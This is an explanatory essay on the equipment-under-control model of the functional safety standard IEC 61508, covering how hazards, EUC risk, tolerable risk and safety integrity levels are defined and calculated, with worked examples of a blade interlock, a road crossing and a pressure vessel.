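# The equipment-under-control model in IEC 61508 and where it places hazards

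## What IEC 61508 covers and the words it uses

IEC 61508 is the general international standard for safety functions carried out by electrical, electronic and programmable systems. Typical examples are the emergency shutdown of a chemical plant, railway signalling, and the interlock that controls the dose from a radiotherapy machine. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publishes the standard in seven parts. Part 4 of the current edition, *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2010), contains the definitions. Engineers use these definitions to decide what is dangerous about a piece of equipment, how much of that danger people will accept, and which systems must keep it down to that level.

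In its introductory guide to the standard, IEC (2004) explains the vocabulary using a small machine with a blade that rotates under a solid hinged cover. When someone lifts the cover for routine cleaning of the blade, an interlock trips (a switch that stops one thing when another opens). An electrical circuit then cuts power to the motor and applies a brake, so that the blade stops before a hand can reach it.

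A hazard analysis determines what this protection has to do. For the blade, it might find that the cover must not rise more than 5 mm before the brake acts, and that the blade must stop within one second. A risk assessment then determines how dependable the protection has to be. This depends on how badly the blade could hurt someone, from a bruise to the loss of a hand, and on how often people lift the cover, which could be many times a day or less than once a month. The resulting specification is that when the cover rises 5 mm or more, the motor must lose power and the brake must stop the blade within one second, and that this must work at SIL 2, the second of four bands for how rarely a safety function may fail dangerously.

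The figures are illustrative, but they depend on each other. If the blade took ten seconds to stop, sensing the cover at 5 mm would give little protection, and the designer would probably want a lock that held the cover shut until the blade had stopped.

### Harm, hazard and risk

The 2010 definition of harm covers "physical injury or damage to the health of people", damage to property and damage to the environment. A blade that flies off and wrecks a nearby machine therefore causes harm even if the room is empty. The 2004 guide was narrower. It defined safety as freedom from unacceptable risk to people's bodies and health, and counted damage to property or the environment only where it went on to hurt somebody.

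Even the wider definition leaves out financial loss without property damage, breaches of privacy, and unfair loan decisions. These omissions hardly matter for blades and boilers, but they matter more for software whose output is mostly text and decisions.

IEC 61508 defines a hazard as a "potential source of harm". A note to the definition includes both dangers that act quickly, such as fire and explosion, and those that damage health over years, such as the release of a toxic substance. The definition does not mention failure, fault or malfunction, so a machine can present a hazard while working correctly. A rotating blade, for example, is a hazard even when it is well maintained and turning at its intended speed, because the sharpness and motion that make it useful can also cause injury.

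Three further terms describe the path from hazard to injury. A hazardous situation is one in which someone is exposed to a hazard, as when a cleaner opens the cover over a spinning blade. A hazardous event is one that may result in harm, such as the blade running on after the cover has opened. The harmful event is the cut. IEC points out in a note that whether a hazardous event results in harm depends on whether anyone is exposed to its consequences and whether they can escape them. If the blade runs on under an open cover while the cleaner is across the room, the event is still hazardous but causes no injury.

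Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. Two workshops with identical machines face the same hazard, but their risks can be quite different if one cleans the blade every hour and the other once a month.

Tolerable risk is the level of risk that people accept in a given context, "based on the current values of society". The definition includes no number, so somebody has to judge what people will accept, and the answer differs between a commercial kitchen and a nuclear plant, and from one decade to the next. Residual risk is the risk that remains once the protective measures are in place, such as the risk that an interlock fails when someone needs it. Safety is freedom from *unacceptable* risk, so a machine can be safe in the standard's sense even though its blade could still cut off a finger.

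The definitions also cover "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which IEC defines as use that the supplier did not intend but that may result from readily predictable human behaviour. One example is a cleaner who tapes down the interlock switch to save time. A designer who knows that cleaners do this cannot reasonably dismiss it as somebody else's fault.

### The parts that protect

A safety function is an action that brings the equipment to a safe state, or keeps it there, when a particular hazardous event threatens. For the blade, the safe state is standstill, and the safety function is the sequence of sensing the cover, cutting the power and braking. Some equipment, such as an aircraft in flight, is safe only while something keeps controlling it.

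A safety-related system is one that carries out one or more safety functions. The 2010 definition requires it to be *designated*, meaning that somebody has named it as the system that will reduce the risk to the tolerable level and has specified how dependable it must be. Other devices on the machine may also reduce the risk, but without that designation they are not safety-related systems.

A safety-related system includes everything needed to carry out the safety function. In the IEC guide's blade example, this means the interlock switch, the electrical circuit, the contactors (heavy-duty switches for the motor current), the motor and the brake. A person can also be part of the system if the function depends on a critical action by an operator.

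The motor is on that list because stopping the blade, and so protecting the cleaner, depends on how the motor behaves when it loses power. But the motor also makes the blade dangerous by driving it. So even in the IEC's simplest teaching example, the dangerous part and the protective part share a component. Engineers can accept this because a motor without power is easy to understand. It is less clear that they could accept it if the shared component were much less well understood.

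Functional safety is the part of overall safety that depends on these protective systems working correctly. The guide's example is an electric motor that can overheat. A thermal sensor in the windings that cuts the power in time is an instance of functional safety. Insulation that withstands high temperatures may protect against the same hazard, but it is not functional safety because it does not have to respond to anything. Likewise, the interlock on the hinge of the blade cover is functional safety, but the solid cover itself is not.

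The IEC treats functional safety as one of several ways to deal with a hazard, and the guide gives "primary importance" to other means, such as designing the hazard out. For example, a cleaning jet that made it unnecessary to open the cover would be better than a very good interlock.

The term "failure" is introduced here, with the protective system. The higher the integrity a safety function needs, the lower its likelihood of dangerous failure must be. The IEC guide's list of causes of dangerous failure includes worn hardware, software errors, human error and dips in the power supply, but also an incorrect specification and the omission of a safety function that some mode of operation needed. If the hazard analysis had set the permitted gap at 50 mm by mistake, the interlock would work as designed every time, and a cleaner could still lose a finger. Under IEC 61508, that is a dangerous failure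 caused by the specification.

The analysis therefore treats the blade as a source of harm in itself, but considers the interlock mainly because it might fail.

### Who writes the standard and who uses it

Subcommittee 65A of the IEC, "System aspects", writes IEC 61508. It belongs to the technical committee for industrial-process measurement, control and automation, and this origin shows in the standard's examples and approach. National committees comment and vote on the drafts. The published standard is a recommendation for international use. Independent bodies, not the IEC, certify that products conform to it.

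The seven parts divide the work as follows.

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| 1 | General requirements, including the analysis of hazards and risks |
| 2 | Requirements for the hardware and the system as a whole |
| 3 | Requirements for software |
| 4 | Definitions and abbreviations |
| 5 | Example methods for choosing safety integrity levels |
| 6 | Guidelines for applying Parts 2 and 3 |
| 7 | An overview of techniques and measures |

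Parts 1 to 4 have the status of a "basic safety publication", so other IEC committees should draw on them, wherever applicable, when they write standards for their own fields. The process industry has IEC 61511, which The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* places under the same subcommittee as IEC 61508. Machinery has IEC 62061, and the revision in IEC (2021) aligned its definitions with Part 4 of IEC 61508, among other changes. A sector standard uses the sector's own terms and can remove the need to consult IEC 61508, so many engineers work with the IEC 61508 scheme without having read the standard itself.

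The basic status does not extend to medical equipment that complies with the IEC 60601 series, or to "low complexity" systems, in which every component has well-defined failure modes and engineers can completely determine how the system behaves under fault. The IEC guide's example of a low complexity system is a set of limit switches that operate contactors to cut the power to an electric motor, which is almost the same as the blade's interlock. The standard mainly concerns more complex systems, usually containing software, for which nobody can in practice work out every failure mode or test all possible behaviour.

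The guide's list of safety-related systems includes anti-lock brakes, fly-by-wire flight controls and a decision support tool whose erroneous results affect safety. The decision support tool does not act on anything physical, and harm occurs when a person acts on its wrong information.

Deliberate attack is mostly outside the standard's scope. The 2004 guide left out precautions against unauthorised people damaging or interfering with the protective systems. For the third edition, the subcommittee has included malevolent acts in the hazard and risk analysis but left security requirements to other standards.

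### Editions and current status

The IEC published the first edition of IEC 61508 between 1998 and 2000, with Part 4 appearing on 3 December 1998. The second edition replaced it on 30 April 2010 and remains in force more than sixteen years later.

The third edition has been slow to arrive. In October 2022, Ladkin (2022) announced on a system safety mailing list, in *IEC 61508 Committee Draft of Edition 3 published*, that the first full draft was out for comment, and predicted that parts of it would make some people very unhappy. National committees voted on IEC's 2025 draft of Part 1 between February and May of that year. That draft cites the 2014 version of ISO/IEC Guide 51, a general guide, whereas the second edition took its definition of harm from the 1999 version, so the wording of that definition may change. Voting on the final draft closed on 13 November 2026.

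As of early December 2026, the IEC has not published the new edition. Its 2026 entry for Part 1 still lists the edition as in development, and the 61508 Association, which nominates members to the British committee that shadows subcommittee 65A, expects it in early 2027. Until it is published, the 2010 definitions apply. The planned changes include clarifying how the standard's scope applies to artificial intelligence.

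The equipment-under-control (EUC) model assumes that the equipment doing the useful work brings the hazard and that something else protects people from it. An AI system may do both, since its harmful output can come from the AI model working well, and part of the protection may be behaviour that developers have trained into the same model. It is unclear whether engineers can still use this division to find and reduce the danger in such a system, or whether they would have to redraw it first.

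## The equipment and its control system as the place of the hazard

The EUC model starts from the equipment that does the useful work. IEC 61508 defines this equipment under control (EUC) as "equipment, machinery, apparatus or plant" that serves some activity. The definition names manufacturing, the process industries, transport and medicine, and ends the list with "or other activities". IEC already used this definition in a draft of December 1997. On the blade machine, the EUC is the motor, the blade and the frame that carries them. The definition is not limited by size or technology, and "or other activities" extends it to nearly any use.

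Under the definition, an EUC need not be a single machine. Fowler (2022), an independent safety consultant, suggests in *IEC 61508 Viewpoint on System Safety in the Transport Sector* that the flow of traffic along a road, the movement of trains along a track and the flow of aircraft through a portion of airspace can each count as an EUC. The argument is that cars and aircraft are equipment, people use them for transportation, and the definition does not require the equipment to be one object or to have one owner. In Fowler's view, every EUC is inherently hazardous.

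Reading the definition this widely can help an analyst find hazards that a narrower reading might miss. Air traffic controllers are needed mainly because two aircraft can be on course to collide, and that hazard belongs to the traffic as a whole. An analyst who took one aircraft as the EUC would find hazards from its fuel, engines and altitude, but might treat the other aircraft as background.

A wide reading of "hazard" can include too much, though. *Definitions and Terminology*, a chapter on the vocabulary of system safety, considers defining a hazard as any condition of a system that could cause an accident in combination with some plausible state of its surroundings. Without refinement, this would make a routine airline flight a hazard, because the aircraft could meet a storm. The chapter therefore reserves the word for something that substantially raises risk. But if only a rise in risk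 counts as a hazard, the everyday danger of an activity becomes the baseline and is left off the hazard list. IEC's "potential source of harm" keeps that danger on the list and leaves the analyst to name particular situations, such as two aircraft on converging paths, so that the list does not include every flight.

The EUC control system takes signals from the equipment and instructions from the people who run it, and its outputs make the equipment behave as they intend. On the blade machine, this would be the start button and the speed control. Fowler's examples from transport are railway signalling, air traffic control, and the controls of a road vehicle together with its driver, so a control system can consist largely of people.

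A note in the 1997 draft says that the control system is "separate and distinct" from the EUC, whereas Fowler allows that it may be an integral part of it. The difference matters little because the analysis takes the two together. EUC risk is the risk arising from the equipment or from its interaction with its control system. *Safety Systems* (2024), a lecture from the University of Edinburgh, has a diagram in which the equipment and its control system jointly produce "utility + risks", with the safety functions off to one side. It also notes that software can do harm only through the EUC, so a bug in a blade's speed control, for example, can't hurt anyone until the blade turns.

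### Three steps before any protection exists

IEC 61508 organises the work into a lifecycle of sixteen phases, from the first idea for a system to its decommissioning. The first three are concept, overall scope definition, and hazard and risk analysis.

In the concept phase, people who know the operation and the engineering supply the information needed to describe the equipment under control (EUC), its control system and its environment in enough detail for the later phases. They have to decide what the EUC and its control system consist of, which Fowler warns is not always obvious. The environment includes operating, legal and maintenance conditions as well as physical surroundings, so the description of a road includes speed limits and planned roadworks.

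The scope phase takes that description and draws a boundary around the analysis. The question now is how much of the equipment, and which of its dangers, this particular analysis will deal with. Lundteigen (2026), in *Functional Safety*, teaching material from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, gives some rules of thumb:

- A whole ship is too large for one EUC, because the risks of the propulsion system differ from those of a storage room. The analyst should split it by system, by area, or both.
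- A propeller on its own is too small, because its interaction with the engine is vital to understanding the risks.
- For dangerous fluids, a natural unit is a tank or a compressor, and the analyst should check which pipes in and out of it matter.
- For fire, a whole room works better, since the analysis then covers every source of fire in it at once.

If the boundary is badly placed, the analysis can miss a hazard. IEC notes that engineers may have to alternate several times between defining the scope and analysing hazards.

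In the hazard and risk analysis, analysts work within that boundary to identify the hazards, hazardous situations and hazardous events of the EUC and its control system. They work out the sequences of events that lead to each one, which sometimes reveals a way to remove the hazard instead of protecting people from it. They also determine the risk of each hazardous event, or at least its consequences. Much of this often happens in a workshop, where people from several disciplines use checklists to help each other think of what could go wrong. The results are recorded in a list of hazardous events. In the next phase, each event gets a safety function, and the size of the risk determines how dependable that function must be.

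The analysis up to this point includes no safety systems because, as Lundteigen stresses, they are not part of the EUC and engineers add them only after assessing the hazards. Even if a plant has had an emergency shutdown system for twenty years, the analysts have to assess its hazards as if that system were absent. In a lecture slide, *IEC 61508 (Definitions)*, Johnson notes beside the definition of EUC risk that engineers should assess it independently of the countermeasures that reduce it. Engineers can't work out how much protection a machine needs from a risk figure that already assumes the protection.

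Separating a machine from its protective measures can be difficult. On the blade machine, the analysis clearly has to leave out the interlock, but the solid cover is less clear. If the designer counts the cover as part of the machine, the danger begins when a cleaner lifts it. If the designer counts it as a protective measure, the analysis has to start with an exposed blade in an open room. Either choice can work, but the designer has to make it in the first two phases and keep to it.

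Fowler argues that parts of the transport industry skip this stage, and that some safety assessments in European rail and air traffic management concentrate on how reliable the protective systems are and pay too little attention to the danger those systems are there to reduce. Because Fowler judges these assessments against IEC 61508, the criticism is good evidence that practice in those sectors departs from the standard, but it does not show that their trains and aircraft are less safe as a result.

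### Normal operation, faults, misuse and attack

On the equipment side, IEC 61508 also covers hazards that arise without a malfunction, although it is commonly said to define hazards as malfunctions. Clause 7.4.2.3 of Part 1, which *Cybersecurity in IEC 61508:2010 and IEC 61511:2016* reproduces, requires engineers to determine the hazards of the EUC and its control system in every situation they can reasonably foresee. These situations include faults, predictable misuse, and acts that are malevolent or unauthorised. Faults are therefore one kind of circumstance among several. Fowler summarises the range as normal, abnormal and failure conditions. The clause also calls for particular attention to abnormal or infrequent modes of operation, which implies that analysts must examine normal modes too.

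The blade machine, without its interlock, gives an example of each:

- **Normal operation:** the blade turns at its intended speed and a cleaner reaches in.
- **Fault:** the control system restarts the motor by itself while the cleaner is at work.
- **Misuse:** someone props the cover open to watch the blade run.
- **Malevolent action:** someone who wants to cause damage sets the speed so high that the blade breaks up.

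The newest of these is malevolent action, which IEC added to the scope of the standard in the 2010 edition. The chapter on cybersecurity gives the example of a chemical reactor whose reaction gives off heat. An intruder who lets in more of the reactants can raise the temperature to a hazardous level, even if every valve responds correctly to its signals. An intruder can also make a known hazard more frequent. If engineers expected the temperature to run high once a year and an attacker makes it happen every day, the estimates behind the safety analysis no longer hold.

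The obligation is fairly weak, however. Engineers "shall" consider such actions when they identify hazards, but the clause says only that they "should" carry out a security threats analysis if they find an attack reasonably foreseeable.

The malfunction reading may come partly from the first edition (1998), in which the scope of Part 1 covered "possible hazards caused by failures of the safety functions", as distinct from hazards of the electrical equipment itself, such as electric shock. The phrase described the subject of the standard, and the failures it mentioned were failures of the protection, but a reader could easily take it as a definition of "hazard". IEC dropped the phrase in 2010, and the scope now refers to achieving a tolerable risk through safety-related systems.

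Engineering habit may be another source. Lundteigen advises that the hazardous events in a risk analysis should be those that represent "a significant deviation from regular operation". In the example of a washing machine, the hazards are the rotating drum and the water, which are present in every wash, and the hazardous event is the door opening while the machine runs. This works well for a machine inside a casing, where only a deviation exposes people to the danger, but less well for a road, where people and vehicles meet in regular operation.

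### How much credit an ordinary control system can have

A good control system prevents a lot of harm in normal operation. For example, a reactor's temperature controller keeps the reaction cool, though it is not considered a safety system. An analyst who assumes the controller almost never fails may be tempted to conclude that dangerous temperatures are rare, the EUC risk is small, and the plant needs little protection.

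Under IEC 61508, engineers who assess the risk from the equipment under control (EUC) may not claim a dangerous failure rate below 10⁻⁵ per hour for any single function of its control system, unless they treat the control system itself as safety-related and apply the standard to it. That rate is one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours, or about 11 years of continuous running.

Suppose engineers believe the reactor's controller loses control dangerously once in five years. That is about 2.3 × 10⁻⁵ failures per hour, which the limit permits, although they still need data to support it. Once in 50 years is about 2.3 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, which is lower than the limit allows for an ordinary control system. If they want to claim that rate, they must bring the controller up to the requirements of the matching safety integrity level. Otherwise, they can leave it as an ordinary control system and claim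 no better than the limit.

For functions that work continuously, SIL 1 covers dangerous failure rates from 10⁻⁶ up to 10⁻⁵ per hour, so the limit is where the SIL scale begins. A claim of one dangerous failure in 50 years falls in SIL 1, and a claim of one in 500 years would fall in SIL 2. The rule restricts only what engineers may assume about the controller, which may well perform better.

The limit also applies to each function separately. A plant with 50 control functions, each failing dangerously at the permitted rate of once in 11 years, would average more than four such failures a year. A large plant that relies on ordinary controls will therefore still need protection.

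The distinction between control and protection does not follow the physical division between systems. The 1997 draft of the definitions already allowed engineers to implement safety functions inside the EUC control system. Fowler lists railway signalling as an EUC control system because it keeps the trains moving as intended. But the safety of the railway depends on signalling throughout normal operation, and Lundteigen notes that control functions of this kind fall within functional safety. Many signalling functions meet SIL 4, the most demanding safety integrity level.

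### A pedestrian crossing

Fowler illustrates the steps with a hypothetical example of people who need to cross a busy road. The EUC is the flow of road traffic in the area where it could conflict with pedestrians. Fowler places the pedestrians in the operating environment because the traffic endangers them and not the other way round.

For the concept phase, the analysts would then need to know the mix of cars, buses, lorries and cyclists, and how it changes over the day and the week. They would also need to know the width of the road, the visibility, the usual weather and any schools or hospitals nearby. Finally, they would need to know the pedestrians' age and mobility, and how inclined they are to take risks.

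The road also has a control system before anyone installs a traffic light, because drivers tend to obey signs and avoid hitting people. Fowler thinks this would probably keep the risk tolerable without further protection where both traffic and pedestrians are sparse. But it becomes substantially less effective as the flows increase, so analysts should be very careful about claiming credit for it. The loss of effectiveness may be because doubling both the vehicles and the pedestrians on a stretch of road roughly quadruples the number of pairs that could meet.

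For the scope, the analysis might cover only the designated crossing area and only hazards that the traffic causes. It would leave out collisions between vehicles, and vehicles that run into pedestrian-only areas. Within that boundary, Fowler finds three hazards:

- **Conflict:** moving traffic and pedestrians both intend to occupy the same area of road at the same time.
- **Driver failure:** a driver does not act to avoid a stray pedestrian.
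- **Pedestrian failure:** a pedestrian does not notice an oncoming vehicle.

The conflict is the main hazard and, unlike the other two, it does not require anybody to fail. The two flows need the same piece of road even when every driver is alert and every vehicle is in good order.

This affects what the engineers build. The conflict hazard exists only when pedestrians and moving traffic are in the same place at the same time, so the requirement is to keep them safely apart in time, space, or both. Signals would meet this requirement, and so would a footbridge or an underpass. A list of only failures would lead more naturally to driver training, better brakes and warning signs, and engineers might never consider a bridge.

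The list also depends on the boundary. The table gives some alternatives to the one in the example.

| Boundary | Effect on the list of hazards |
|---|---|
| Collisions between vehicles are in scope | Adds the car that runs into another car that has stopped for a pedestrian |
| The pavement is in scope | Adds the vehicle that leaves the road and hits people who were not crossing |
| The EUC is a single vehicle | Faults in brakes and steering and errors by the driver fill the list, and the conflict between the two flows is easy to miss |
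| Pedestrians are part of the control system | The pedestrian who does not notice a vehicle becomes a failure of the control system instead of an event in the environment |
| The EUC is the set of signals at the crossing | The list is mostly malfunctions, such as a green light for both flows at once |

Fowler's example shifts to one of these alternatives. In the concept phase, the control system is the drivers' behaviour, but in a later phase it is the actions of both pedestrians and vehicles to avoid each other. The three hazards stay the same, but the limit on credit would then apply to the care taken by pedestrians as well as drivers.

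Treating the signals as the EUC is the most serious mistake, because they are the protection. An analyst who did this could find that the signals almost never fail but miss that they give an elderly pedestrian too little time to cross.

Changing the control system can matter as much as changing the boundary. In 2021 Grant Shapps, then the UK transport secretary, tweeted that 85% of road accidents involve some human error, and presented self-driving cars as a way to make journeys safer. Fowler calls this muddled thinking. Great Britain had 1,752 road deaths in 2019, according to official statistics, and Fowler estimates that human error played some part in about 1,450 of them. A more reliable automated driver might prevent many of those deaths.

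But human drivers are part of the EUC control system, and they also avoid accidents on millions of occasions that never appear in the statistics. A manufacturer who replaces the driver would therefore have to show that the automated system prevents those accidents at least as well. This objection does not show that automated cars are more dangerous. That would require comparing how often human and automated drivers have accidents under similar conditions, and a count of human errors does not provide that comparison.

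## How the equipment's risk sets the target for a safety function

Once analysts have listed the hazardous events, they decide how dependable the protection against each one must be by comparing the EUC risk without any protective measures to the tolerable risk. Bell, a former chair of the IEC working group on functional safety, draws the two risks as points on a single scale, with the protective measures filling the distance between them.

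EUC risk is the risk a plant would have without protection. If the plant already has protection, analysts have to estimate how often the hazardous event would happen without it and how bad the consequences would be. IEC suggests estimating the frequency from failure rates in comparable situations, from databases or by calculation. The estimate includes operator mistakes, such as closing the wrong valve.

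The necessary risk reduction is how much the EUC risk must fall to reach the tolerable risk. All the protective measures together, whether electronic, mechanical or as simple as a wall, have to achieve it. They rarely match it exactly, so the actual reduction is usually somewhat larger and the residual risk is below the tolerable level.

### Putting a number on tolerable risk

To calculate the target, someone has to express a judgement about tolerable risk as a number. IEC's 2025 draft of Part 5 lists inputs to that judgement, including legal requirements, regulators' guidelines, industry standards, expert advice and discussions between the parties involved. It also includes the views of the people exposed to the danger among the important factors. In offshore oil and gas, according to Lundteigen, companies often accept the loss of a main safety function, such as the control room or the escape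 routes, no more than once in 10,000 years. The limit for a single hazardous event that could cause such a loss is typically ten times stricter.

A risk target for employees usually covers all the risks that the most exposed person faces at work, so if that person faces ten hazards, the ten risks combined must stay within the target. Engineers can add up all the risks to that person or, if they need an early decision, give each safety function a percentage of the total. The limit for members of the public is normally lower than for employees. Organisations often set a separate limit on the frequency of accidents that could kill many people at once, because the public reacts more strongly to one accident with a hundred deaths than to a hundred accidents with one death each.

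The target for a safety function may be only a minimum. Under the principle that risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable", which comes from British safety law, the owner has to keep reducing any risk that lies between intolerable and negligible until further measures would cost grossly more than they are worth.

### Three modes of operation and four levels

The form of the target depends on how often the safety function has to act. In low-demand operation, it has to act no more than once a year on average. An emergency shutdown system usually works like this, and a fault can develop unnoticed during the months or years between demands. Engineers therefore measure such a system by its average probability of failure on demand, the chance that it does not work when needed.

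In high-demand operation, the function has to act more than once a year, like the interlock on a blade cover that cleaners lift every day. In continuous operation, the function keeps the equipment safe as part of normal running, as railway signalling does. In both modes, the function is measured by its average number of dangerous failures per hour. If the interlock breaks, someone will lift the cover within hours, so the frequency of hazardous events depends on how often the interlock breaks and hardly at all on how many times a day people lift the cover.

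IEC 61508 divides both measures into four safety integrity levels.

| SIL | Probability of failure on demand (low demand) | Factor by which the function reduces the risk (low demand) | Dangerous failures per hour (high demand or continuous) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10,000 to 100,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |
| 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 1,000 to 10,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 100 to 1,000 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
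| 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10 to 100 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |

The figures for continuous operation are much smaller than those for low demand mostly because the two use different units. A year has about 10⁴ hours, so a continuous function at SIL 2 has a dangerous failure less than about once in 100 years. A low-demand function at SIL 2 that faces one demand a year also fails less than once in 100 years.

The IEC does not allow anyone to claim a probability of failure below 10⁻⁵ on demand, or a failure frequency below 10⁻⁹ per hour, for a safety function that a single system carries out. It considers these limits about the best that relatively complex systems can achieve at present, though a simple system might do better. Some industries exclude SIL 4 because they think building and operating a SIL 4 function is unrealistic. At the other end of the scale, a function that may fail more than once in ten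 demands has no SIL.

The probability of failure on demand is an average over time. Hidden faults accumulate until a proof test, which exercises the whole function, finds them. The residual risk is therefore lowest just after a test and highest just before the next one. If faults appear at a steady rate, the peak is about twice the average. Where tests are far apart, IEC suggests setting a maximum probability of failure for the moment just before a test, or requiring the function to stay within its SIL for a set share of the time, such as 90%.

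### A pressure vessel

In this invented example, a vessel in a chemical plant over-pressurises 0.1 times a year because its ordinary control system loses control of the pressure. That is about 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ failures per hour, just above the lowest rate engineers may claim for a control system they do not treat as safety-related. Each event has a 0.2 chance of killing one person and never kills more than one.

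The EUC risk is 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 deaths a year, or one death in 50 years. If the tolerable risk is 10⁻⁵ deaths a year, or one death in 100,000 years, the risk has to fall by a factor of 0.02 / 10⁻⁵ = 2,000.

One option is an electronic shutdown function that senses the pressure and closes the feed valve. If this function has to provide the whole risk reduction, its probability of failure on demand must be no more than 5 × 10⁻⁴ (1 in 2,000), which falls in SIL 3.

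IEC gives the same rule in terms of frequencies. The probability of failure on demand must not exceed *Fₜ* / *Fₙₚ*, where *Fₜ* is the tolerable frequency of the hazardous event and *Fₙₚ* is its frequency with no protection. Since one event in five kills someone, the tolerable frequency is 10⁻⁵ / 0.2 = 5 × 10⁻⁵ events a year. Dividing this by the unprotected frequency of 0.1 gives 5 × 10⁻⁴ again.

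Suppose the vessel also has a relief valve, a spring-loaded mechanical device that opens under excess pressure, and that it fails once in 100 demands. If the valve is independent of the shutdown function, it reduces the risk by a factor of 100, leaving a factor of 20 for the shutdown function. That function is then allowed to fail once in 20 demands, a probability of 0.05, which is SIL 1. The relief valve has no SIL because functional safety standards do not cover the design of purely mechanical equipment, but it lowers the requirement for the electronic function by two levels.

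The figure of 0.1 events a year has to be the frequency without the valve. Otherwise the calculation would count the valve twice.

The SIL of the shutdown function depends heavily on the inputs. Each row of the table below changes one figure in the example and keeps the relief valve.

| Change | Total factor needed | Factor left for the shutdown function | Required SIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,000 | 20 | 1 |
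| The vessel over-pressurises every two years | 10,000 | 100 | 2 |
| The relief valve fails once in 10 demands | 2,000 | 200 | 2 |
| The tolerable risk is 10⁻⁶ deaths a year | 20,000 | 200 | 2 |
| The tolerable risk is 10⁻⁴ deaths a year | 200 | 2 | None |

The second row falls exactly on the border between SIL 1 and SIL 2, and in such cases Lundteigen chooses the stricter level.

Real vessels usually have more than one possible cause of over-pressure. Engineers in the process industry often handle this with layers of protection analysis, which uses a table with one row for each cause. They multiply the frequency of each cause by the failure probabilities of the layers that would stop it, and add up the results. In Lundteigen's example, the existing layers allow an explosion about once in 833 years, against a limit of once in 10,000 years. Adding a shutdown function that fails once in 20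 demands reduces the frequency to about once in 16,700 years. The ordinary control system can also count as a layer if it did not cause the event, with a failure probability of 0.1 at best.

Engineers often lack good figures and use a risk graph instead. On this chart, they choose a category for the severity of the harm, the time people spend in the danger zone, the likelihood of the event and people's chance of avoiding it. The path through the chart leads to a SIL. The reasoning is the same as for the vessel, but the tolerable risk is implicit in the chart's calibration.

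### What the arithmetic assumes

The calculation for the vessel is simple, but it relies on several assumptions.

The calculation assumes that the analysts know all the hazardous events. They calculate the risk reduction for one event at a time, so an event missing from their list gets no safety function. If corrosion could burst the vessel at normal pressure, neither the shutdown function nor the relief valve would respond, and the figure of 10⁻⁵ would account for only part of the risk.

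Analysts estimate the frequency of over-pressure for an unprotected vessel and then apply it to a protected one, which assumes that protection does not change the demand rate. But operators who trust the shutdown function may run the vessel closer to its limit. If over-pressure then happened once a year, the risk would be 10⁻⁴ deaths a year, ten times the tolerable level, even though every component worked as specified. Protection can also create demands, for example when a spurious trip in one unit causes a pressure surge in the next.

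Multiplying 100 by 20 is correct only if the layers are independent, meaning that a failure of the relief valve does not make a failure of the shutdown function more likely. If a single blocked pipe could disable both (a common cause failure), the true factor might be far below 2,000.

**The parties agree on a tolerable risk.** In the table above, the shutdown function needs no SIL if the tolerable risk is 10⁻⁴ deaths a year, and SIL 2 if it is 10⁻⁶. If the owner, the regulator and the neighbours disagree by that much, more precise data about the vessel will not settle which SIL the function needs.

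The calculation assumes that the equipment has a safe state and that the safety function, working as specified, can reach it in time. For the vessel, this means closing the feed before the pressure gets too high. The probability of failure on demand covers only whether the function does what engineers specified. If the reaction kept producing gas after the feed had closed, the shutdown function could work on every demand and the vessel could still burst.

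The last assumption is harder to meet for some harms than for others. IEC asks, in a footnote on the page of its 2025 draft about accidents with many deaths, what the safe state of a society could be if a safety function were to mitigate such risks, and which SIL would be appropriate. It does not answer either question there.

### What a SIL means for software

A calculated failure probability makes the most sense for parts that wear out, because engineers can count how often relays and valves of a given type fail and combine the results. Until the 1980s, most protective systems used relays. Many engineers distrusted the programmable controllers that began to replace them, partly because a software fault could stay hidden until particular operating conditions triggered it.

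Software faults come from mistakes in the specification, design or code, not from wear, and every copy has them. *Controls and Machine Protection Systems* (Carrone, 2016), a paper on protecting particle accelerators, begins with the first flight of the Ariane 5 rocket in 1996. The guidance software tried to convert a number into a format too small to hold it, and the computer shut down. The backup computer had the same software and had shut down for the same reason a fraction of a second earlier. The rocket broke up about 39 seconds into its flight sequence, although the hardware of both computers was working.

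IEC 61508 divides safety integrity into two parts. Hardware safety integrity concerns random failures, whose rate engineers can estimate reasonably well and reduce by installing duplicate hardware. Systematic safety integrity concerns failures caused by mistakes, and identical duplicates do little to prevent those.

For software, the SIL sets how rigorous the development must be. Part 3 has tables of techniques, such as formal methods (mathematical descriptions of what a program must do), modular design and coding standards. According to Bell, the tables grade each technique for each SIL, from "highly recommended" to "not recommended". SIL 1 requires roughly what a careful engineering company would do anyway, including documented and repeatable processes, thorough testing and independent assessment, and higher levels add to these requirements.

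Carrone objects that carefully following good processes does not necessarily produce software that meets its SIL, and that even if it did, nobody could prove it. Proof would require measured failure rates, and testing would take impracticably long to provide enough evidence. Carrone accepts, however, that following the process increases confidence in the software.

The strength of this objection depends on the target. If a function fails with probability *p* on each demand, its chance of passing *n* independent tests in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that *p* is below a target *p*₀, engineers need about 3 / *p*₀ tests without a failure.

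- The vessel's shutdown function at SIL 1, with a target of 0.05, needs about 60 tests.
- The same function at SIL 3, with a target of 5 × 10⁻⁴, needs about 6,000 tests.
- A continuous function at SIL 4, with a target of 10⁻⁸ failures per hour, needs about 3 × 10⁸ hours without a failure, or some 34,000 years.

Sixty tests are easy to run, and 6,000 may be possible on a simulator. But the tests have to resemble real demands, and a change to the software may mean repeating them all. So the objection seems weak for a simple function at SIL 1 and very strong for a continuous one at SIL 4, where no realistic amount of testing could confirm the target failure rate.

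In the introduction to its 2025 draft of Part 1, IEC accepts that the probability of systematic failures "cannot in general be quantified". The draft bases the requirements on industry experience and judgement, and allows engineers to treat a safety function's target as achieved if they have met all the requirements of the standard.

Choosing software development methods by SIL is a sensible way to decide how much care a piece of software needs. It also lets engineers use software for demanding safety functions, including where it detects faults that relays would miss. But a SIL means something different for software than for a relay. Industrial experience may well show that the methods required at SIL 3 leave fewer faults than those required at SIL 1. It is much harder to show that they make dangerous failures a hundred times rarer, which is the difference between the two levels in the table.

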